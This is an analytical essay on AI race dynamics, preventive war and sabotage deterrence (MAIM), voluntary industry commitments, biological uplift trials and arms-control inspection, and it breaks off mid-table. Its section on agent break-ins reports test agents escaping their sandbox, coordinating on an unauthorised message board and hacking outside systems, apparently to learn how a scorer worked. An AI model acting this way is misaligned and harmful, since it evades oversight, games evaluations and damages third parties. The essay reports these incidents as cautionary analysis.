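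A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows down, it gives up (1 − g)α of growth. When the risk of disaster is constant once capability passes safety, the kind of game depends on how that risk compares with these two amounts. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), joint restraint can't last. If it is between the two amounts, both racing and restraint are stable, much as in a trust dilemma. If it is above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing is not stable, because a firm does better to slow down for a while even if its rival races.

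With α at 2, β at 1 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, the boundaries are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at three-quarters of top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Safety research therefore helps by reducing what firms give up when they keep pace with it. But if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader may prefer to keep racing, because even if it pauses, it risks disaster until safety catches up.

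Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. If a firm hides its progress for a time before deployment, it can race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival can't close. If developing safely is half as fast as racing, six months of hidden racing gives the firm a lead equal to three months of progress at full speed. In the middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough.

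Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China, but their model assumes that a firm that falls behind earns less and can still race in response. If one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, its rival might never get the chance to respond, and the threat of racing later would then deter nobody. How much repeated interaction encourages restraint therefore depends on whether winning would end the competition.

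The payoffs are also guesses. The 15% risk in the model by Roussel and colleagues is their judgment from surveys that asked about different kinds of bad outcome, and how bad a catastrophe would be is even harder to estimate. A small change in the payoff for racing alone can turn a game where restraint is rational with two-thirds confidence that the other side will hold back into one where no level of confidence is enough. Governments are likely to disagree about the numbers, and they don't need to agree exactly, but each must be convinced that the other prefers joint restraint to winning alone.

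## Fear of a decisive lead: preventive attack, sabotage and deterrence

A government may believe that its rival prefers joint restraint today but doubt that the rival will still prefer it after a breakthrough in AI. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a state that expects to fall behind may decide to attack while it still can.

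In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states fight at all. Both sides lose something in a war, so there should be a deal that both prefer to fighting. He concluded that rational leaders fail to reach such a deal only if they have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it, or if they can't commit themselves to keeping the deal.

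### When attacking looks better than waiting

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would do damage worth 0.1 to each of them. Today each would win half the time, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. An equal split would give each 0.5, so both prefer to settle.

Now suppose one state is about to make a breakthrough that would give it a 90% chance of winning a war. War would then be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to that state, so it would never concede more than 0.2. The declining state can fight now for 0.4 or wait and get at most 0.2. The rising state could promise to keep the equal split, and both would gain if it kept its word. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that the promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

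If it has time, the rising state could instead compensate the declining state before the breakthrough. Suppose the prize yields its benefits gradually. If half of them come before the breakthrough, the rising state can hand over all of that half, worth 0.5, and the declining state will prefer this to war even if it gets nothing later. If only a tenth come before the breakthrough, the rising state can offer 0.1 now and at most a fifth of the rest later, for a total of 0.28, and attack will look better to the declining state.

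The danger therefore comes from changes in power that are both large and rapid. Powell (2006) shows that such changes can also cause war when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Advanced chips also affect future bargaining power, because a government that sells them to settle one dispute makes its rival stronger in the next.

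All this concerns preventive attack, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it thinks its enemy is about to. Schelling's burglar and householder face the danger of pre-emptive attack. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain Powell's argument that the two kinds of attack have a similar logic, because a state that doesn't strike first gives its opponent the advantage of doing so. Pre-emptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually isn't.

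Writers on AI often blur the distinction between pre-emptive and preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds a significant risk of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops superintelligence, and attributes it mainly to the commitment problem. Most such attacks would be preventive, because a government worried about a rival's next model usually has time to try something else first, unlike one that has detected incoming missiles.

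An attack may not solve the problem either. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that existing theories of the commitment problem don't adequately explain how the wars it causes give way to peace. After an attack, a country can rebuild its data centre, its researchers will still know most of what they knew, and it will have a new reason to work in secret.

### Whether AI could give anyone a decisive lead

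*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sizes of lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in anything short of nuclear war. A state with a "strategic monopoly", which is a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense, could also defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and this would leave them at its mercy.

Some think a country might gain a decisive lead by having AI systems do AI research without human involvement. If thousands of copies of a capable system made research ten times faster, a year would bring a decade of progress. A country that reached this point six months before its rival could gain five years of progress before the rival began automating its own research. A small lead could therefore grow large quickly enough to tempt the rival to attack preventively.

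In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even this would probably not produce a strategic monopoly. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating its army, so it is dangerous to invade even if it is much weaker. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and an enormous AI-driven boom in the American economy would not change that.

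A state would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence to escape this situation. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If, for example, an attack had 1,000 essential steps and each had an independent 99.9% chance of working, the attack would have a 37% chance of success. At 99.99% per step, the attacker would still have about a 10% chance of failing, and could lose several cities if it did.

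Better predictions would help less than one might expect. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict the result, because it lacks the information. Fearon thinks the outcomes of wars are similarly unpredictable, because they depend on countless small events. An AI could still estimate the odds, but leaders would have no comparable cases to check the estimate against.

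The target can also adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI might reveal where missile submarines are. Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could then move some of their submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively. A very good missile shield would encourage states to deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

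Fearon also objects to assuming that a hypothetical AI would have every power that physics allows. He argues that no policy would make sense against such a system, and neither would racing to build it, since nobody could safely trust even their own leaders with it.

He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. He also accepts that a modest improvement in the odds of a first strike could set off a dangerous arms race while the other side restored its deterrent. In a crisis, it could make each side more afraid that the other would strike. AI could also help a state seize territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

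The argument is convincing against the idea that the first country to build AGI could conquer the other great powers. It is weaker for countries without nuclear weapons, and it does not rule out subnuclear dominance. Nuclear weapons also discourage preventive war, because they increase the losses from fighting. If each side lost 0.3 by fighting in the earlier example, attacking today would be worth only 0.2, and the stronger state would later concede up to 0.4 rather than fight. But a government that wants to stop an AI project may choose an action that risks much smaller losses than war.

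### Beliefs, ambiguity and speed

Leaders may not believe Fearon, though, and Mueller warns that their beliefs can be enough to start a war. He cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they expected a decisive defeat in the AI race.

Mueller also gives reasons why China might not attack. It could let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. If that were its plan, sabotage would damage research it hoped to use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AGI to a nervous rival. This is difficult for the United States, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims and have more influence than the government over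 what people believe about AGI.

Two other contributors to the volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, disagree about whether faster progress would make these fears more dangerous. Kreps thinks the worst time is before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to building it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the period before AGI. Once AGI arrives, it might help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

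Brundage considers speed itself the danger. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, contact between the two militaries and strategic thinking, whereas AI could change the balance within weeks or months. Automated military systems might react to each other so quickly that a war escalated before anyone could intervene. He also saw signs in 2025 of the corner-cutting he warns about. External testing of new models lasted only days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos to the public in 2026 is an exception.

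Part of the disagreement is about when advanced AI will arrive. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so hurrying might remove a decade of uncertainty. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he was roughly right, hurrying would remove little uncertainty and would use up the time left for diplomacy.

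Kreps's argument also requires that rivals can follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and the size of their computing facilities. She admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open while its rival stays secretive. Brundage seems to have the better case, because a race gives both sides reasons to hide their progress. Speed also leaves less time for the advance payments that could persuade a declining state to wait.

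### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear of attack could hold both sides back. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

A state that raced for a strategic monopoly would threaten its rivals whether or not it kept control of its AI. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would have little reason to start the project.

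The possible responses they describe escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally wider hostilities, which could include threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

MAIM works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to agree not to build underground, just as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each superpower remained vulnerable to retaliation.

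They add other conditions. Each government must understand the ladder, so that it doesn't mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Large data centres should be far from cities. Governments must keep large numbers of AI chips away from extremists and reckless regimes, whom threats may not deter. Governments also have to distinguish data centres used in a bid for superintelligence from those that run ordinary services.

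The threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a nuclear attacker risks losing its cities, whereas a state whose AI project fails may lose only time and money. Suppose success is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, and sabotage stops 80% of attempts. An attempt then returns twice its cost on average, so the state still tries. Sabotage would deter it only by stopping more than 90% of attempts or by carrying some further punishment.

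A commentary from the Lowy Institute argues that deterrence fails altogether in the "suicide region" that Tan describes. But this argument assumes that rivals can't stop the leader before it deploys. If they can, rushing may only provoke them to act sooner.

### Objections to the threat

A government can threaten only the projects it knows about, and a site training a superintelligence may look like any other large data centre. AI systems could also do research in existing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to provide some of the missing information. They also think the threat of sabotage would give countries a reason to admit inspectors, to keep their ordinary data centres from being attacked. They suggest that AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets, but admit that this is speculative. Both governments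 would also have to trust the inspecting system.

Even with good information, governments would have to decide when to act. AI usually improves in small steps, and no single step is obviously worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and colleagues see no clear moment at which anyone will have reached AGI, so they suggest watching for specific abilities instead, including fully autonomous AI research. But companies are likely to automate their research gradually, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that setting thresholds is an open-ended problem. They also write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, which in practice lets the most nervous government set the threshold.

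Mueller points out that an exact red line makes a threat more credible, but the rival also learns from it how far it can safely go. And leaders don't always enforce their red lines, as American and Russian leaders have shown over the past decade.

Covert sabotage appeals to Hendrycks and colleagues partly because it causes little diplomatic damage, but secrecy also makes it easy to misread. If engineers mistake sabotage for a technical fault, their government won't learn that its rival is serious. It may also retaliate against a country that did nothing, if they mistake a fault for sabotage. In discussing attacks on power grids and water systems, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that difficulty in identifying the attacker raises the risk of escalation between great powers. They propose that each side make its readiness to act widely known in advance. This would help a victim understand an attack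 after tracing it, but wouldn't help trace it. Mueller recommends better methods of attribution, which would threaten nobody.

The victim might also retaliate. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI projects would not deter a country that was already losing the race, because it might gladly sacrifice its own projects to stop the leader's more valuable ones. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and the conflict could escalate. Because the leader has more to lose from such an exchange, MAIM suits China better than the United States as long as American companies lead, so Washington has more reason to resist it.

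Hendrycks and colleagues hope to limit conflict through a clear escalation ladder, remote data centres and cyber capabilities that make missiles unnecessary. They say they are not advocating attacks but analysing a situation that may soon exist between the major powers, as earlier strategists did with mutual assured destruction. This is only partly convincing, because they also recommend that states improve their ability to disable threatening projects. If both governments followed this advice, each would see the other preparing to attack one of its most valuable industries, which could create a new security dilemma.

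### A substitute for an agreement or a step towards one

MAIM could begin without a treaty, since governments need only recognise that they can disable each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger it and states would break any treaty that lacked verification and a threat of force.

But they don't want the standoff to last for decades. In their best case, the danger of sabotage leads rivals to accept inspections and perhaps joint off-switches, while economic growth makes them less hostile. The rivals could then develop superintelligence slowly under international supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits.

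MAIM is therefore more useful as preparation for an agreement than as a replacement for one. To make it stable, rivals would have to limit how well they protect their data centres, allow some inspection and decide which projects are too dangerous. If they could agree on that, they could probably agree to limit the projects too. Without such understandings, MAIM leaves each government free to attack whenever it becomes frightened enough. Brundage similarly distinguishes threats that enforce agreed safety standards from attacks by states that have no such standards.

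An agreement would also have to deal with the commitment problem, which sabotage only postpones. The agreement could slow the shift in power so that neither side expected a sudden loss, or the leader could compensate its rival in advance, for example with access to AI services or a share of the profits. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well and neither side has much to gain by backing out. A country with a decisive advantage would have a lot to gain from that, so the limits and payments would have to begin before any country had such an advantage.

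## Companies and armed groups as sources of fear and of cooperation

Even if the United States and China agreed in time on limits, they would be limiting systems that companies build, and those companies compete with each other as well as with foreign rivals. Governments also have to worry about terrorists and criminals, who could use advanced AI but would never sign an agreement about it.

### Why governments let companies race

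An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors, so it faces much the same choice as a state in a race. But American AI companies, unlike states, already have a government above them that could make them all slow down together, and some of them have asked it to step in. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that regulation was the best way to slow development because it would also cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

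The US government has refused to slow AI development significantly, largely because of China. On 21 May President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order he signed in June asks for 30 days to review new models, down from 90 in an earlier draft. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) still called on him to publish the framework for these voluntary reviews. After Amodei's essay, Trump again rejected a significant slowdown, saying America couldn't give up its lead (Asianet Newsable, *Slow Down AI?*).

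The race between states makes the race between companies harder to stop, and the companies' progress in turn gives foreign rivals more to fear.

Companies can't easily make an agreement among themselves either, because American competition law may forbid it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act prohibits. An existing law that protects joint research would cover only part of such a deal. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said companies needn't wait for an exemption or legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. He is probably right about steps each company takes alone, such as admitting outside evaluators. A shared timetable for training new models would carry much more legal risk.

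Critics also doubt the companies' motives. The investor Michael Burry thinks a slowdown would protect the current leaders from competition, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich companies could afford to comply with the rules. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, but such an agreement might be illegal and would not bind other companies. The cartel objection is stronger, though Amodei's later proposal would partly answer it by exempting smaller companies. A newcomer that caught up with the leaders would still have to bear the costs.

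Congress could act without the president by overriding a veto, but it would be difficult. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who wants much stricter rules, notes that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks that modest measures such as whistleblower protections might get that many votes, but that rules strong enough to slow the race would not.

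### What the companies promised in 2026

The government did not require restraint, so the companies made voluntary promises. Most of these promises either require little of the companies or depend on what rivals do.

| Commitment | What it promises | On what condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, February | To pause development if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic has a significant lead | Anthropic, which also publishes risk reports |
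| *Pacing the Frontier*, employees' letter, July | Nothing on the companies' behalf | None | Nobody |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, September | To give outside evaluators access like an employee's | None | The evaluators |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Internal controls, outside audits and oversight by the board | None | Each company's own staff, auditor and board |
| Anthropic, November | To delay training its next model by at least six weeks | None, but Anthropic may change its plans | Anthropic |

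Anthropic had previously promised to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the February policy, the news site Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise therefore applies when Anthropic would lose least by pausing and lapses when rivals are nearly level, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners, according to race models. In June Anthropic also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. Both conditions make sense for a company in a trust dilemma, but neither helps to resolve the dilemma.

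The July letter came from employees of the leading companies, who can pressure their employers but can't commit them to anything.

Amodei's September essay proposed more specific steps. Every leading company would admit independent evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace with government help, and the United States would finally seek agreements with authoritarian states, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", according to a passage quoted in International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. They could examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished product. They could also publish their main findings without the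 company editing them, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The right to publish matters most to outsiders, who would otherwise have to rely on the company's account of what the evaluators found.

It matters who the evaluators are. Amodei had in mind evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture has a large financial reason to stay on good terms with the company it is evaluating.

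The same day, Altman agreed that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He supported a slower pace but insisted this did not mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected coordination. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that every laboratory already has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm.

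If Zuckerberg is right, companies face no security dilemma, because each would go at a safe speed whatever the others did. But a company can pay damages only up to what it is worth, and a large enough catastrophe would cost far more than that. Nobody could collect damages after losing control of a superintelligence. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability is not enough on its own.

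Other executives suggested different ways for companies to check on each other. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thinks competitors should have a week or two to test each new model, since they understand the technology and have a reason to keep each other honest. They would also have a reason to exaggerate any fault that could delay a rival's launch. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The industry would probably have to fund it, because testing needs expensive staff and computing power.

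On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, assign staff to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board read the results. The Accord also asks companies to make sure their models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways" (quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

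The Accord adds no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. An auditor judges whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. An auditor could therefore approve controls that work perfectly but are too weak.

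The published commitments include no slowdown, which may explain why Zuckerberg could sign them two weeks after rejecting a coordinated one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, and a future Congress could quote that back to them.

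In November Anthropic took a step that might involve a real sacrifice. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into more capable ones, though it could use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days and allowing regulators to block models that pose unacceptable risks. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

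Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened, since no outsider saw the original date or will see training begin. The one partial check is that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock-market listing, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. Tech Trenches therefore believes that Anthropic moved something, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. A rival that doubted Anthropic's word would have little reason to slow down in response.

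UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders replied within hours and proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. By then the two leading companies were asking for rules that would bind them both, but their government was still declining to make any.

### Why armed groups worry every government

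Armed groups present the opposite problem, because no government can negotiate for them and most are already breaking the law. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects AI's worst effects on national security to come from the "democratization" of weapons of mass destruction. He argues that terrorists, lone individuals and groups with unclear links to states will find such weapons easier to get.

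States that can make biological weapons still have reasons not to use them, including the risk to their own people, the threat of retaliation, and treaties that forbid the weapons. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not care about any of these. Fearon says that if AI let people everywhere design and release a deadly infectious disease, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Even one in 100 million would be 80 people.

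Fearon thinks the difficulty of producing dangerous agents has protected the public so far. Someone who knows how to make an agent must still make and spread enough of it to kill many people, and police can more easily notice a large operation. A disease that spread by itself would remove much of this protection. Fearon also worries about laboratory accidents, and about AI making it easier for small groups to obtain radiological or even nuclear weapons. He presents these views as his best guess.

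A common enemy gives the United States and China a reason to cooperate. Fearon compares their position to that of the United States and the Soviet Union, which realized that they both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would also restrict them less than a limit on their own progress, because each could keep building powerful models as long as it controlled who could use the most dangerous abilities.

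But a terrorist needs only one model, so everyone's safety depends on the most careless developer. If American companies restricted access and a Chinese company released an equally capable open-weight model, the American restrictions would achieve little. Each government therefore has good reason to restrict access only if it expects the other to do the same, which makes restricting access a trust dilemma too.

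Dual use makes biotechnology even harder to control, and Fearon considers this problem far worse for biotechnology than it was for nuclear weapons. The knowledge that could help someone make a disease also helps scientists develop vaccines and drugs, so limiting access to it could delay treatments for millions of people. Prohibited work is also hard to detect, which is one reason biotechnology falls in the "dead zone" for arms control.

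Fearon is even less hopeful about propaganda. AI could help small groups spread distrust and make it harder for societies to act together, but governments run influence campaigns themselves and don't want to give them up.

### How much AI helps a novice

The best direct evidence on whether AI gives untrained people laboratory skills comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial published in February 2026. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

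Only 5.2% of the people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the main sequence of tasks, or about four people and five people. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its biggest advantage was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, but even this could have been chance. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

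This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but those were more than a year old by late 2026. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The reported uplift is to capable organisations rather than novices, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. Amodei wrote the same month that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks that Mythos had revealed. Fearon's argument is about future AI, and no trial has yet shown that an untrained person can make a chemical or biological weapon with AI's help.

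### Break-ins by AI agents

The clearest evidence of danger in 2026 came from the companies' own tests. The attack on Hugging Face in July began when about 1,200 agents escaped the environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Holland & Knight reports that roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

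According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed the attack four days earlier, before OpenAI knew that it was the source. OpenAI paused some of its training after the finding.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

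Amodei acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did very little economic damage, but thought that similar behaviour by stronger systems could be far worse. Such accidents could also cause trouble between states. If an American company's agents shut down a Chinese hospital by mistake, officials in Beijing might not be able to tell whether it was an accident or an attack, and an American denial would sound the same either way.

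### Whether the incidents made governments more willing to talk

The timing suggests that they helped, since the United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel in September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, in which an AI agent gained unauthorised access to systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be a similar breach by an AI agent in either country.

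But the two governments had been quietly discussing an emergency channel since at least May, when their main worry was Mythos, so the July attack can't have started the talks. Triolo is also an outside expert describing what the channel might be for. No American or Chinese official has said on the record that the break-ins changed their government's position. The break-ins may have made an existing idea more urgent and given the two sides a concrete example to discuss, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

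There is better evidence of a change in American domestic politics. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described how alarm about the agents merged with public anger about data centres. That anger was already growing, so the attack was probably not the only cause of the change. These are also commentators' judgments, and Wiblin expects that changing Trump's mind or overcoming his veto would take another shock at least as great.

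Neither the US nor the Chinese government accepted a slowdown after the incidents. Trump refused one, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "curb China's AI development", according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips. A shared fear of runaway agents seems to have been enough to get the two governments to discuss accidents, which they can do without falling behind in the race.

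Even that limited cooperation depends on the companies. Triolo points out that each government would first have to require its own developers to report serious incidents, since it can't warn the other government about incidents it doesn't know about.

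## What past arms control shows about when rivals agree

A channel for reporting accidents would leave the United States and China free to build whatever they like. Rivals have seldom agreed to limit what they build. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling because two rivals could both cut their forces and keep the same balance of power for less money. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of global output.

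Coe and Vaynman think rivals fail to agree on arms control partly because inspections reveal too much. Inspectors who search a military base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat, but in their view this can't be the whole answer, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect.

### Enough inspection, but not too much

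Suppose one state could secretly build a new weapon and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Coe and Vaynman say a deal must meet two requirements. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state has no reason to try it (transparency). But they must not reveal so much that the second state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal (security).

The two can clash, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a cheat has a 10% chance each month of finishing the weapon, spends 0.2 points a month on the work, and would end up 20 points better off by succeeding than by getting caught. The expected gain from a month of cheating is then (0.1 × 20) − 0.2 = 1.8 points. But the cheat loses the rewards of the deal, worth 5 points, if inspectors catch it before it finishes the weapon, or if it finishes, because everyone will then know. If inspectors have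 a chance τ of catching it each month, the expected loss is 5 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), so cheating stops being worthwhile once τ reaches about 29%. If success were worth 40 points instead of 20, τ would have to reach 73%.

Suppose the deal is worth 45 to the inspecting state, an attack is worth 40, and its spies alone have a 10% chance of catching a cheat. If every extra 10 percentage points of detection makes an attack worth 1 point more, inspections can raise the chance of detection, τ, to 60% before attacking becomes the better choice, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. If every extra 10 percentage points makes an attack worth 4 points more, the limit is 22.5%, and no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

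So rivals can agree without inspections when spies and satellites catch enough cheating on their own. Otherwise they need inspections, and can agree only if inspectors would learn little of military value beyond whether the other side is cheating.

Without this trade-off, a deal would always be possible in the model, even over a decisive weapon that one side could build quickly. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see the cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never made the deal. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both sides can arm, but they assume that neither can get far before the other reacts. This makes the results less encouraging for AI, because a government that had stopped its own programme would start its response from further behind.

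Iraq is the most striking of these cases. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The United States couldn't confirm the suspension from outside. It was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier teams of UN inspectors. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Full inspections of these sites would have shown his enemies how to reach him, so Iraq obstructed the inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

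Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection of their numbers "clearly unnecessary". Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so France insisted on inspectors. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If the French had seen what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", they might have doubted Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

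Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could have avoided inspections by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. A ban on every AI training run above a certain size takes the same approach.

The arms races studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but the rivals would not necessarily have saved all this money without it.

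### Fear, and who goes first

The main agreements since 1945 differ a great deal in what they limited and how the parties checked it.

| Agreement | What it covered | How the parties checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous nuclear work | International ownership and inspection | The Soviet Union rejected it |
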